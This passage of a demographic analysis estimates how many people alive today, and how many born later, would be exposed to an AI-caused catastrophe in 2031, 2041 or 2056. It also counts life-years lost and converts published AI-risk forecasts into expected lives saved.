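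Medical advances from AI would greatly raise the count only if AI became good at medicine early and the catastrophe came many years later. If very capable AI arrives soon and kills everyone soon afterwards, there is no time for clinical trials. If it arrives late, people alive today will have only ordinary medicine for most of the years before then.

### Disasters before the catastrophe

AI could also raise death rates before any final catastrophe. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones, political breakdown and major war, all of which might come from systems short of AGI. He thinks a dramatic change in mortality around that time is more likely to be a rise than a fall. The slow pace of medicine supports this view, since new treatments have to go through clinical trials that weapons don't need. In his pessimistic test case, mortality doubles.

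The effect of doubled death rates depends heavily on how long they last. If all death rates doubled permanently in 2026, there would be 870 million fewer survivors in 2056. If they doubled for five years and then returned to normal, there would be about 260 million fewer survivors in 2031 but only 68 million fewer in 2056, because most of the additional victims would have died by then anyway.

The ages of the victims matter as well. Suppose a disaster in the near future kills 5% of the world's population, or 415 million people:

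| Who dies | Fewer survivors in 2056 | Change in the surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Only people aged 65 and over | 8 million | −0.1 points |
| People of all ages equally | 290 million | −3.5 points |
| Only children under 15 | 398 million | −4.8 points |

A pathogen that was deadliest to the old, as COVID-19 was, would lower the 2056 count much less than a war or famine with the same death toll. A disaster that struck all ages equally would have to kill about one person in eight, or just over a billion people, to lower the 2056 share by as much as halving every death rate would raise it.

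## How many people born in the meantime would also be exposed?

In the UN's medium scenario, 9.88 billion people will be alive in mid-2056, and about 3.9 billion of them will have been born after mid-2026. A catastrophe that killed everyone in 2056 would kill roughly two of these younger people for every three people alive today.

### Adding up births and deaths

The exposed population on any date follows from one identity:

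exposed population = survivors + interim births − deaths among the interim-born

The left-hand side is the world's total population. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN's medium projections for 1 July as 8.63 billion in 2031, 9.23 billion in 2041 and 9.88 billion in 2056. The last two terms together give the number of people born in the meantime, who will be under 5 in 2031, under 15 in 2041 and under 30 in 2056.

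A catastrophe in 2031 would also expose about 645 million people born in the meantime. Liu lists that many children under 5 in 2030, and the figure hardly changes in a year.

We can estimate the number for 2041 from the age groups for 2050. People born between mid-2026 and mid-2041 will be 9 to 23 in mid-2050. In Liu's figures, 1,935 million people are aged 10 to 24 that year, and shifting the range to ages 9 to 23 adds about 4 million. Adding back the roughly 14 million who will have died between 2041 and 2050 gives about 1.95 billion people born in the meantime and alive in 2041.

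For 2056, we start with the 3.12 billion people born after mid-2026 who will be alive in mid-2050. About 20 million of them die over the following six years. New births, at roughly 132 million a year minus infant deaths, add about 770 million, for a total of 3.88 billion.

The table gives every term of the identity in billions. The deaths among people born in the meantime come from the 2026 life table, with some allowance at the later dates for falling child mortality.

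| | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the present population | 7.99 | 7.28 | 6.00 |
| Interim births | 0.67 | 2.02 | 4.03 |
| Deaths among the interim-born | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Exposed population | 8.63 | 9.23 | 9.88 |
| Interim-born as a share of the exposed | 7.5% | 21% | 39% |
| Exposed people per survivor | 1.08 | 1.27 | 1.65 |

The 2031 column is off by 0.01 because of rounding. The survivor counts here are the total population minus people born in the meantime, and they are within about 10 million of the life-table estimates.

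Between 2026 and 2056, the exposed population grows by 19%, while the number of people alive today who are still living falls by 28%. Using today's population of 8.3 billion therefore overstates how many of them would still be alive in 2056 by 2.3 billion, and understates the total number of people exposed by 1.6 billion. Some time in the 2060s, people born in the meantime will outnumber those who are alive today and still living. The exposed population keeps rising until 2084, when it peaks at 10.29 billion in the medium scenario.

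Our World in Data puts births at a steady 130 million to 140 million or so a year over the coming decades. Women are having fewer children each, but births will hold steady because there will be more women to have them. The United Nations expects the number of women aged roughly 15 to 49 to grow from nearly 2.0 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s.

Child mortality affects this estimate much less than it once would have. Deaths of children under 5 fell below 5 million in 2023 for the first time in recent history. Even if no one born in the meantime died before 2056, the exposed population would be only 1.5% larger.

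### What fertility changes

Fertility could affect the number of survivors only indirectly, for instance through deaths in childbirth. Pregnancy and childbirth account for 1 in 4 deaths among women aged 15 to 24 in low- and lower-middle-income countries, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Highlights 2026*. But young women make up a very small part of the 2.3 billion people alive today who will die by 2056.

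The number of people born in the meantime depends on future birth rates. The UN's low and high scenarios eventually differ from the medium scenario by half a child per woman, but the gap grows in steps. It is about 0.25 births per woman in 2024–28 and 0.4 in 2029–33, according to Our World in Data (2024).

To convert those steps into births per year, we multiply the change in children per woman by the number of women at each year of age in the main childbearing years. That number is about 60 million now and will be about 67 million once today's 10-to-14-year-olds reach their late twenties. At that point, half a child more or fewer per woman would change annual births by about 33 million, a quarter of the total. By the 2050s the effect compounds, because the oldest people born in the meantime will be having children themselves.

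The published scenarios diverge in 2024, so by mid-2026 the low scenario already has nearly 40 million fewer toddlers than the medium one. Because those toddlers are part of the present population, taking survivors directly from the low scenario would make this difference look like deaths. The next table therefore lets the scenarios differ only from mid-2026 onwards. Figures are in billions.

| | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
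|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, any fertility scenario | 7.99 | 7.28 | 6.00 |
| Interim-born, low fertility | 0.55 | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| Interim-born, medium | 0.65 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| Interim-born, high fertility | 0.75 | 2.35 | 4.8 |
| Exposed population, low fertility | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Exposed population, medium | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| Exposed population, high fertility | 8.7 | 9.6 | 10.8 |

As a check, the same arithmetic starting from 2024 gives 8.9 and 10.4 billion people in 2050. These figures match the UN's low and high totals in *UN population scenarios* (Nater, 2024).

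If a catastrophe struck in 2031, higher or lower fertility would change the exposed population by only about 1%. By 2056, the low-fertility and high-fertility scenarios differ by nearly 2 billion people. In the low-fertility scenario, the exposed population barely grows after 2041 because births only slightly outnumber deaths.

Half a child per woman is a bigger change than most policies could plausibly bring about. Nater also describes a scenario in which all births to girls under 18 stop immediately. In that scenario, the world would have 9.6 billion people in 2050, within about 100 million of the medium projection.

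### Are births already running below the medium scenario?

Humanity's fertility is probably now below replacement, though the gap so far is small. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue in *Terra Incognita* that this is likely the case as of 2026, for the first time in history. Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young and slightly higher for the world as a whole.

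The two economists fitted a statistical model to data on 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a movement shared by all of them from each country's own trend. The shared part peaked in 1978. The separate national trends now push fertility down. Of these, 219 are negative, and none is levelling off.

The paper's "below replacement" estimate of world fertility is close to the UN's. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives its figure for 2026 as about 2.2 or lower, and the UN's figure for 2024 was 2.25. A difference of 0.05 amounts to about 3 million births a year, which over thirty years would reduce the number of people born in the meantime by roughly 90 million.

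The forecasts diverge much more than the current estimates do. 红星新闻 reports that the paper's model has world population peaking at 9.0 billion in 2056, and contrasts this with the UN's peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. For a catastrophe in 2056, the relevant UN figure is the 9.88 billion projected for that year, nearly 0.9 billion more than the paper's. If fewer births after 2026 account for the whole gap, about 3.0 billion people born in the meantime would be alive in 2056, close to the number in the UN's low scenario.

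The forecast depends on today's downward trends continuing for decades, but the paper is tentative about why fertility is falling. It rejects the usual explanations and offers "modernity itself" as a conjecture. It predicts a small rebound where women have merely postponed having children, and not much more without a large change in society. It also predicts that East Asia will probably stay near one child per woman. The UN is more optimistic about countries with very low fertility. Its medium projection has South Korea rising from 0.72 to 1.30 children per woman by 2100, according to Nater.

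The UN's revisions give some support to the pessimists. Its population projection for 2100 is about 700 million lower than a decade ago, partly because fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China, fell further than the UN expected. Over the same decade, its estimate of the chance that world population peaks this century rose from around 30% to 80%.

The Economics Observatory also says that world fertility may already be below replacement, but it cites earlier calculations by Fernández-Villaverde, so this isn't independent confirmation. At least one official forecast, however, is higher than the UN's. A 2026 US Census Bureau report, as relayed by Vesti.az's *Человечество пересекло исторический демографический рубеж* (2026), projects about 10.23 billion people in 2060, 240 million more than the UN expects.

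The medium scenario's estimate of 3.9 billion people born in the meantime is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and 3.0 to 3.9 billion seems a reasonable guess for 2056. The argument makes little difference to the estimate for 2031.

### Where the interim-born will live

A much larger share of the people born in the meantime will live in Africa than of the people alive today. Nigeria has 2.9% of the world's people in 2026 but nearly 6% of its births. According to a Pew Research Center analysis covered in Acts Social's *Africa on track to hold nearly half the world's young people* (2026), Africa has 19% of the world's population and 28% of its under-25s, and its share of under-25s is on course to reach 46% by 2100. If that share rose in a straight line, it would be about 35% in 2056, and some 1.4 billion of the people born in the meantime would live in Africa, most of them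 south of the Sahara.

Projections by income level show the same shift. Nearly all people aged 15 to 24 in 2050 will have been born after mid-2026. The UN Population Division expects 69% of them to live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, up from 59% of that age group in 2025. It projects that the number of people this age will rise by 16% in those countries by 2050, with much of the growth in sub-Saharan Africa, and fall by nearly 24% in richer countries.

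The UN sorts countries by when their populations peak, and we can work out from its percentages where everyone exposed in 2054 would live:

| Countries whose population | People in 2024 (billions) | Change by 2054 | People in 2054 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| peaked before 2024 | 2.3 | −14% | 2.0 |
| peaks between 2025 and 2054 | 0.8 | +5% | 0.9 |
| is likely to keep growing through 2054 | 5.1 | +38% | 7.0 |

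The first row includes China, Germany, Japan and Russia. In this group, the exposed population shrinks along with the number of survivors, because too few children are born to replace the people who die. The number of women of childbearing age there falls by a third. All of the world's net growth comes from the other two groups, and nearly all of that from the last one, which includes India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States. Nine countries and areas in that group roughly double their populations by 2054, including Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Niger and Somalia.

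The size of the exposed population in 2056 therefore depends heavily on how quickly fertility falls in sub-Saharan Africa, where many countries still have four or more births per woman. 红星新闻 reports that fertility is falling rapidly there too. Whether South Korean women have 0.7 or 1.3 children each makes very little difference to the world total.

### Three ways of counting the loss

"Everyone dies in 2056" can be turned into a number in at least three ways:

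1. people alive both now and on the date of the catastrophe, who are the survivors of the present population;
2. everyone alive on the date, which is the exposed population;
3. everyone alive on the date, plus the children they would have had, and those children's children, and so on.

The first count suits someone who thinks that only people who exist when a decision is made have a claim on the decision-maker. The second suits someone who sees no duty to bring people into existence but thinks that killing a person is wrong whenever that person was born. The third suits someone who thinks it is also a loss if good lives never begin. People who say they care "only about the eight billion" may well have the second count in mind.

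The third count has no natural end, so any figure for it needs a cut-off. Here it stops at births in 2100. Liu's figures for children under 5 imply that births fall from about 134 million a year around 2050 to about 112 million in 2100, which makes roughly 5.4 billion births between 2056 and 2100. In billions:

| | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive now and on the date | 7.99 | 7.28 | 6.00 |
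| Everyone alive on the date | 8.63 | 9.23 | 9.88 |
| Everyone alive on the date, plus later births to 2100 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

With a fixed cut-off, the third count falls as the catastrophe moves later, because it covers everyone alive today and everyone due to be born by 2100, minus those who die of other causes before the catastrophe. Moving the cut-off to 2200 or beyond would raise all three figures in the bottom row by the same amount, and they would soon be far larger than those in the first two rows. Some people discount later generations to limit this growth, and the answer then depends mostly on the discount rate.

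The first count depends on when someone makes it. For a catastrophe in 2056, a count made in 2026 gives 6.0 billion deaths. A count made in 2041 gives about 7.9 billion, because that is how many of the 9.23 billion people alive in 2041 would still be alive in 2056. The later count is nearly 2 billion higher because it includes people born after 2026. A defender of the first count can accept this and say that reasons change as people come into existence. But the defender then knows in 2026 that the number will have to go up later, which makes it an uncomfortable basis for a policy meant to last for decades.

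The three counts also diverge if people have fewer children during a long lead-up to the catastrophe. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change the fertility trends they describe. Suppose that, for whatever reason, births halved worldwide in the ten years before 2056. There would then be about 650 million fewer children under 10 that year.

The first count stays at 6.0 billion, since all of those people were born before the prelude began. If the prelude is a war or a famine, it will also kill some of them, but that is an effect of mortality. The second count drops from 9.9 to 9.2 billion, so the catastrophe kills fewer people even though it is no less complete.

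How to count the third depends on why births fell. If the fall was part of the catastrophe, the missing children still belong in the total, and 650 million people move from "killed" to "never born". If births fell for an unrelated reason, the total excludes those 650 million and any children they would have had by 2100.

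## How many years of life would the survivors still have to lose?

A death toll counts a toddler and a 90-year-old equally. Health economists often count the years of life lost instead, and by that measure people alive today would lose much less in a later catastrophe. At 2026 death rates, they have about 372 billion years of life left in total. In 2056, 70% of them would still be alive, but they would have only 42% of those years left, because every survivor would be thirty years older.

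### The area under the survival curve

Suppose three people will live another 10, 30 and 50 years. Together they have 90 *remaining life-years*, an average of 30 each. Adding up the share still alive in each year gives the same average. That share is 100% for the first 10 years, two thirds for the next 20 and one third for the last 20, which gives 10 + 13.3 + 6.7 = 30. The average remaining lifetime of a group is therefore the area under its survival curve, S(t), which is the share still alive after t years.

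After 20 years, two of the three are still alive, with 10 and 30 years left. They make up 67% of the people but have 44% of the life-years (40 out of 90), and those 40 years correspond to the area under the curve beyond year 20. For the present population of 8.30 billion:

life-years left at date T = 8.30 billion × area under S(t) beyond T

Today's total comes from multiplying the number of people at each age by the life expectancy at that age. The 554 million people aged 40 to 44 have an average of 36.5 years left, or 20 billion between them, and all ages together have 372 billion. That is an average of 44.8 years each, somewhat more than the round 40 years that Bostrom uses. Over the next five years, an average of about 8.14 billion of today's people are alive, so they use up 41 billion life-years and have 331 billion left in 2031. The same subtraction gives the later dates:

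| | Today | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today who are still alive (billions) | 8.30 | 7.98 | 7.22 | 5.81 |
| Share of today's people | 100% | 96% | 87% | 70% |
| Their remaining life-years (billions) | 372 | 331 | 255 | 157 |
| Share of today's life-years | 100% | 89% | 69% | 42% |
| Average years left per survivor | 44.8 | 41.5 | 35.3 | 27.0 |

The two shares differ because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. If the risk were the same at every age, survivors would always have as many years left, on average, as they did at the start, and the two shares would be equal.

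Young people hold most of the remaining years:

| Age now | People now (millions) | Life-years now (billions) | Life-years left in 2056 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1,999 | 138 | 79 |
| 15–29 | 1,901 | 105 | 49 |
| 30–44 | 1,754 | 72 | 23 |
| 45–64 | 1,766 | 47 | 6 |
| 65 and over | 880 | 11 | 0 |

People aged 65 and over make up 11% of the population but have 3% of the remaining life-years. By 2056, people who are children today will have half of the survivors' remaining life-years.

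These figures assume that death rates stay at their 2026 levels. That assumption affects the count of life-years more than the count of lives, because many of today's children will live into the 2090s and benefit from decades of medical progress. If death rates at every age instead fall by 1% a year indefinitely, close to the pace the UN expects up to the 2050s, today's total rises by about a tenth, to 407 billion life-years. The survivors would have 90% of that total left in 2031, 71% in 2041 and 47% in 2056. IHME, a health research institute at the University of Washington, is slightly more optimistic than the UN and forecasts a world life expectancy of 78.1 years in 2050.

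### Lewis's price per year of life

In 2018, Gregory Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, used life-years to test a common belief about work to prevent human extinction, namely that it is worth funding only if we care about people who do not exist yet. Lewis knew of no earlier attempt to work out its value to existing people alone. The estimate goes as follows:

1. The world has 7.6 billion people. Their mean age is 38, and life expectancy is 70.5.
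2. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 70.5 − 38 = 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.
3. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so it is 0.01% in any one year.
4. A project costing a billion dollars a year would cut this risk by a hundredth of itself, from 1% to 0.99% over the century.
5. With some allowance for uncertainty in these inputs, a year of the project lowers the risk by about 1.3 in a million, which saves an expected 330,000 life-years.

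In Lewis's model, saving a life-year costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. That is less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than much of what rich countries spend on healthcare at the margin. Lewis concludes that preventing extinction is a good use of money for someone who counts only existing people, though probably not the best one.

Dividing a billion dollars by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, a third of the mean cost that Lewis reports. The mean is higher because the model treats its inputs as ranges, and the pessimistic ends of those ranges produce very high costs. The $3,000 figure is more useful to a funder who wants to save as many expected life-years as possible.

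The figure of 247 billion is also too low. The mean age of 38 looks too high, since the age groups that Visic republishes give a mean of 34.3 in 2026, and the world was younger in 2018. Life expectancy was 72.4 in 2018, according to UN figures on the statistics site GeoRank, and is 73.8 now.

Even with the right inputs, subtracting mean age from life expectancy at birth underestimates the average number of years people have left, just as it does for a single 60-year-old. For 2026, it gives 73.8 − 34.3 = 39.5 years, while the true average is 44.8. People alive today will die at an average age of 34.3 + 44.8 = 79.1, more than five years above life expectancy at birth.

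There is an exact formula for this error in a stationary population. There, as Goldstein (2009), in *Life lived equals life left in stationary populations*, proves, the mean age equals the mean number of years left. Both can be written in terms of life expectancy at birth, e(0), and the standard deviation of the age at death, σ:

mean age = mean years left = ½ × (e(0) + σ² / e(0))

In a stationary population, subtracting the mean age from life expectancy at birth, e(0), gives ½ × (e(0) − σ² / e(0)), where σ is the standard deviation of age at death. This underestimates the average remaining years of life by σ² / e(0). The method would work only if everyone died at the same age. At 2026 death rates σ is about 22 years, so the error would be 6.4 years. In the real population, which is younger, the error is 5.3 years.

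A better shortcut is to look up the remaining life expectancy of someone of average age. A 34-year-old has about 44 years left, which is within a year of the right answer. This method isn't exact either. *Historical Addendum to "Life lived equals life left in stationary populations"* (Goldstein, 2012) shows that even in a stationary population, remaining life expectancy at the mean age only approximates the mean age.

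Here is Lewis's estimate again with the population, ages and death rates of 2026. The risk, the price and the effect of the project are unchanged:

| | Lewis's inputs | 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7.6 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Average years left | 32.5 | 44.8 |
| Life-years at stake | 247 billion | 372 billion |
| Expected life-years saved per billion dollars | 330,000 | 500,000 |
| Range of cost per life-year | $1,500–26,000 | $1,000–17,000 |
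| Mean cost per life-year | $9,200 | $6,100 |

The correction makes the project a third cheaper per life-year. This helps Lewis's argument, but the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs. Lewis notes that the choice of probability distributions alone can change the result by a factor of two, and that the assumed risk is at the low end of what people worried about the long-term future tend to believe. If the risk is 10% over the century and the project still cuts it by a hundredth, the cost per life-year is ten times lower.

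### Waiting to spend the money

Lewis points out that, on views that count only people alive today, the same billion dollars buys less in ten years' time, because some of those people will have died and their replacements don't count. Such views therefore imply "a fairly short time horizon". The project looks even worse if the risk is lower now than it will be later in the century, which Lewis thinks is plausible.

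People alive today will have about 292 billion life-years left in 2036, so a project that prevents the same amount of risk that year saves 21% fewer of their life-years than one that does so now. In 2056, it saves 58% fewer of their life-years but only 30% fewer of their lives, and the mean cost per life-year rises from $6,100 to about $14,500.

Lewis contrasts this view with one that counts everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes. If someone plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer, the people it kills are still victims. On that view, Lewis expected population ageing to make prevention somewhat less cost-effective over time, because older people have fewer years to lose. The interim-born more than offset that effect, at least until 2056. These figures are in billions of life-years, again at 2026 death rates:

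| | Today | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors of the present population | 372 | 331 | 255 | 157 |
| Interim-born | 0 | 47 | 135 | 240 |
| Everyone exposed | 372 | 378 | 390 | 397 |
| Average years left per exposed person | 44.8 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 41.0 |

The average person loses fewer years in a later catastrophe, but more people are exposed, so the total rises by 7%. In 2056, the interim-born would be about 40% of the exposed population and have 60% of its remaining life-years. Each would lose 62 years on average, compared with 27 for a survivor. Their total remaining life-years would exceed the survivors' from around 2050, more than a decade before they outnumber them. Lower fertility would not change this much. If there were 3.0 billion interim-born in 2056 instead of 3.9 billion, they would still have about 180 billion life-years left.

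### Growing older with more time left

The average years left per exposed person might hardly fall if death rates improve. Sanderson and Scherbov (2005), in *Average remaining lifetimes can increase as human populations age*, proposed measuring a population's age by the years its members have left as well as the years they have lived. One of their measures is life expectancy at the median age, which is about 47 more years for the world in 2026. Half of all people are at ages with more time left than that.

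In Germany, the median age rose from 34.5 in 1960 to 39.9 in 2000, but remaining life expectancy at the median age also rose slightly, from 38.9 to 39.2 years. For Japan, Sanderson and Scherbov forecast that the median age would rise so quickly between 2000 and 2040, from 41.3 to 55.0, that remaining life expectancy at that age would fall from 41.1 to 35.0 years. They expected ageing to slow after 2040 and remaining life expectancy at the median age to recover.

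They also converted the years people have left into an adjusted age. If a 40-year-old in 2050 has 50 years left, and 30-year-olds had 50 years left in 2000, the 40-year-old counts as 30. The median of these adjusted ages is the *standardized median age*. They expected Germany's to rise from 39.9 in 2000 to 43.4 in 2020 and then fall to 35.3 by 2090, even as the ordinary median age reached 52.6.

The historical part of this finding is solid, but the forecasts assume that life expectancy rises by two years per decade, while the UN now expects about 1.4 years for the world. The forecasts are also very uncertain. For Germany in 2090, the 95% interval for remaining life expectancy at the median age runs from 34 to 54 years.

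Worldwide, lower death rates probably wouldn't quite raise the average number of years left to lose above today's level. The average exposed person has 44.8 years left today. In 2056 that figure would be 41 at today's death rates, or 43 to 44 if death rates were a quarter lower. By then, people under 30 would have fallen from 47% of the population to 39%.

The present population can't renew itself in this way. Even if death rates keep falling by 1% a year, the average time its survivors have left to live will fall from 49 years today to 32 years in 2056.

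### Discounting later years

Economists often give benefits less weight the further in the future they are. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life lived in 2056 counts for 41% as much as one lived now. Discounting at this rate halves the remaining life-years of people alive today, from 372 billion to 186 billion. It also narrows the gap between young and old. A child under 5 has about 74 years left and someone in their early sixties has 20, but after discounting, the figures are 29 and 14.

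How discounting affects a later catastrophe depends on when the discounting starts. This table gives the survivors' life-years at each date as a share of today's total, calculated the same way:

| | 2031 | 2041 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 89% | 69% | 42% |
| 3% a year, starting in 2026 | 80% | 49% | 22% |
| 3% a year, starting when the catastrophe strikes | 92% | 77% | 52% |

Discounting from 2026 makes sense for someone deciding what to spend today. It counts a late catastrophe as less bad for two reasons: the survivors are older, and the loss is further away. Discounting from the date of the catastrophe measures how bad it would be for the people living through it. Compared with an early catastrophe, a late one then looks worse than it does without discounting. This is because the years survivors have lived by 2056 are mostly near ones as seen from today, which count heavily,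 but a 50-year-old in 2056 has new near years to lose. With this second method, people born in the interim still have more to lose in 2056 than the survivors, but the gap is small, at about 107 billion life-years to 98 billion.

### Adjusting for health

The survivors would spend some of their remaining years in poor health. Healthy life expectancy allows for this by counting a year in poor health as part of a year. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases*, an analysis from the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates that healthy life expectancy was 63.1 years in 2023, when life expectancy was 73.8. The gap grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023 because medicine has been better at postponing death than at preventing illness.

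Adjusting for health removes a larger share of the life-years left in 2056 than of those left today, because poor health is concentrated in old age. According to World Health Organization figures on GeoRank, healthy life expectancy is 62.1 years at birth, and people who reach 60 can expect another 14 healthy years. Combined with the 2026 life table, these figures imply that a year of life is worth about 0.9 healthy years before age 60 and 0.65 after it. The present population's 372 billion life-years then become about 297 billion healthy ones, and the 157 billion left in 2056 become about 115 billion, since two thirds of those years come after age 60. The share of today's total that remains in 2056 falls from 42% to 39%.

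Future medical progress may add fewer healthy years than the rise in life expectancy suggests. IHME forecasts that life expectancy will rise by 4.5 years between 2022 and 2050, but healthy life expectancy by only 2.6 years, according to the news report *Global Life Expectancy Could Rise By More Than 4 Years by 2050*.

Lewis also expected the health adjustment to be modest. It would halve the value of the years saved only if everyone spent the rest of their lives in a state about as bad as major depression or blindness. With the weights above, the corrected mean cost rises from $6,100 per year of life to about $7,700 per healthy year.

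## How does an uncertain date enter an estimate of lives saved?

Nobody knows when a catastrophe would strike, so an estimate of how many people alive today a project would save has to average the share who would still be alive at each possible date, weighted by how likely the catastrophe is on that date. Based on published forecasts for AI, this average is roughly a half to two thirds.

### From a known date to an unknown one

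If a catastrophe were certain to kill everyone in 2041, preventing it would save 7.22 billion of the people alive today. A project that only lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in ten thousand saves 722,000 of them in expectation, which means the number of lives multiplied by the change in probability. When the date is uncertain, the same calculation applies to each possible date, and the results add up:

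expected present lives saved = ΔP × N × f × Σ w(t) × S(t)

ΔP is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, N is the present population of 8.30 billion, and f is the fraction of living people that the catastrophe kills. The weight w(t) is the probability that the catastrophe happens t years from now, given that it happens at all, so the weights add up to one. The overall probability of catastrophe affects only ΔP. Here f is one, so the catastrophe kills everybody. If it killed half of the people at every age, the estimate would halve.

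Suppose half the risk falls in 2031, three tenths in 2041 and a fifth in 2056. With death rates frozen at their 2026 levels:

| Date | Share of the risk | Surviving share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 50% | 96.1% | 48.1% |
| 2041 | 30% | 87.0% | 26.1% |
| 2056 | 20% | 70.0% | 14.0% |
| Average | | | 88.2% |

Cutting the risk by one in ten thousand saves 0.0001 × 8.30 billion × 0.882, or about 730,000, of the people alive today. The 0.882 is the average share of them who would still be alive when the catastrophe struck, and leaving it out would give 830,000. The UN's medium scenario raises that average by only about half a percentage point.

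If the risk is spread evenly over the next hundred years, the average share of people alive today who would survive until the catastrophe is about 45%. This is their average remaining lifetime, 44.8 years, divided by 100, since hardly any of them will still be alive in 2126. The same cut in risk would then save about 372,000 of them, less than half the unadjusted figure. If death rates fall by 1% a year, the surviving share is 49%.

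Strictly, the weights should describe the risk that the project removes, which may come earlier or later than the rest. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes the risk in one period, r, from the cumulative risk over N periods:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

Thorstad argues that people today can influence the risk in nearby periods much more than the risk in later ones. If a project lowers the risk only during the next ten years, on average 96% of people alive today would still be alive when a catastrophe it prevents would have struck, even if most of the century's risk comes later. A one-in-ten-thousand reduction confined to that decade saves about 800,000 people alive today.

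### Why not just use the average date?

In the three-date example, the average date is 13 years from now, when about 88.9% of today's people will still be alive. The correct figure, which averages the share still alive across the three dates, is 88.2%. Using the average date slightly overstates the answer because the survival curve bends downward for roughly the first 50 years.

For a more extreme example, suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come tomorrow or in 50 years. At the average date, 25 years away, 76% of people alive today would still be alive. That share is 24 points higher if the catastrophe comes tomorrow but 33 points lower if it comes in 50 years, so the average share is 72%.

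The size of the error is roughly

½ × variance of the date × yearly increase in the rate of loss

In the three-date example, the variance is 91. Yearly deaths grow by about 1.5 million each year, or 0.018% of the present population, so using the average date overstates the surviving share by ½ × 91 × 0.018, or 0.8 percentage points. With the risk spread over a century, using the average date understates the share instead. The surviving share is 43% at the average date, 50 years away, but the true average is 45% because the curve flattens in its second half.

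Using the median date, which forecasters often report, can be much worse because the median doesn't depend on how far beyond it the later dates fall.

### Forecasts of catastrophe by date

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced one of the first sets of forecasts that can supply the weights. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts. They debated their forecasts in teams and revised them until 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives medians for AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive and for AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years.

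The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts, which use the 10% threshold and two scenarios. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid-progress scenario.

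The last column is derived from the forecasts:

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 48% |
| 2022 AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 60% |
| 2022 superforecasters, over 10% killed | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 59% |
| 2022 AI experts, over 10% killed | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 63% |
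| 2026 experts, slow progress, over 10% killed | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 67% |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress, over 10% killed | 1% | 5% | 10% | 67% |

In the last row, a tenth of the 10% risk by 2100 falls by 2030, four tenths between 2031 and 2050, and half after that. If the risk is even within each period, the average shares of today's people still alive in the three periods are 98.5%, 87.8% and 44.6%. Weighting these by each period's share of the risk gives 67%. Using the median date, 2050, would give 77%, which is ten points too high.

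Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2100 in these forecasts, but it barely changes the average share of today's people who would still be alive when one struck. This is because it moves some risk from the 2030s and 2040s to before 2030, when only slightly more of today's people would be alive.

These averages are rough. The median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100, so subtracting one median from another doesn't reproduce any one person's view. The assumption that risk is spread evenly matters more. If all the post-2050 risk in the last row fell in the 2050s, the average would be 81%. Including risk after 2100 would lower every average. The rows with the 10% threshold don't give the number of deaths, so they can supply dates for the formula but not a value for f.

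There is some reason to expect earlier dates than the 2022 superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. The tournament could not check forecasts for 2100, so it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a skill that may not help much in forecasting AI if those participants are wrong about it. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put only about 2% of their extinction risk before 2050, which gives an average surviving share of 46%.

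### A date for human-level AI is not a date for a catastrophe

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level don't predict when a catastrophe would kill people, but they may be used for that purpose because they are far more common than forecasts of catastrophe. They also vary a lot. In a debate introduced by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. About 99% of today's people will be alive on the first date and 88% on the second.

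Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible meanings of "timeline". They include the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the moment when AIs are visibly in charge. Only the last of the six, the death of every human being, belongs in the formula with f set to one. According to the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, but even a takeover that soon could leave people alive for years.

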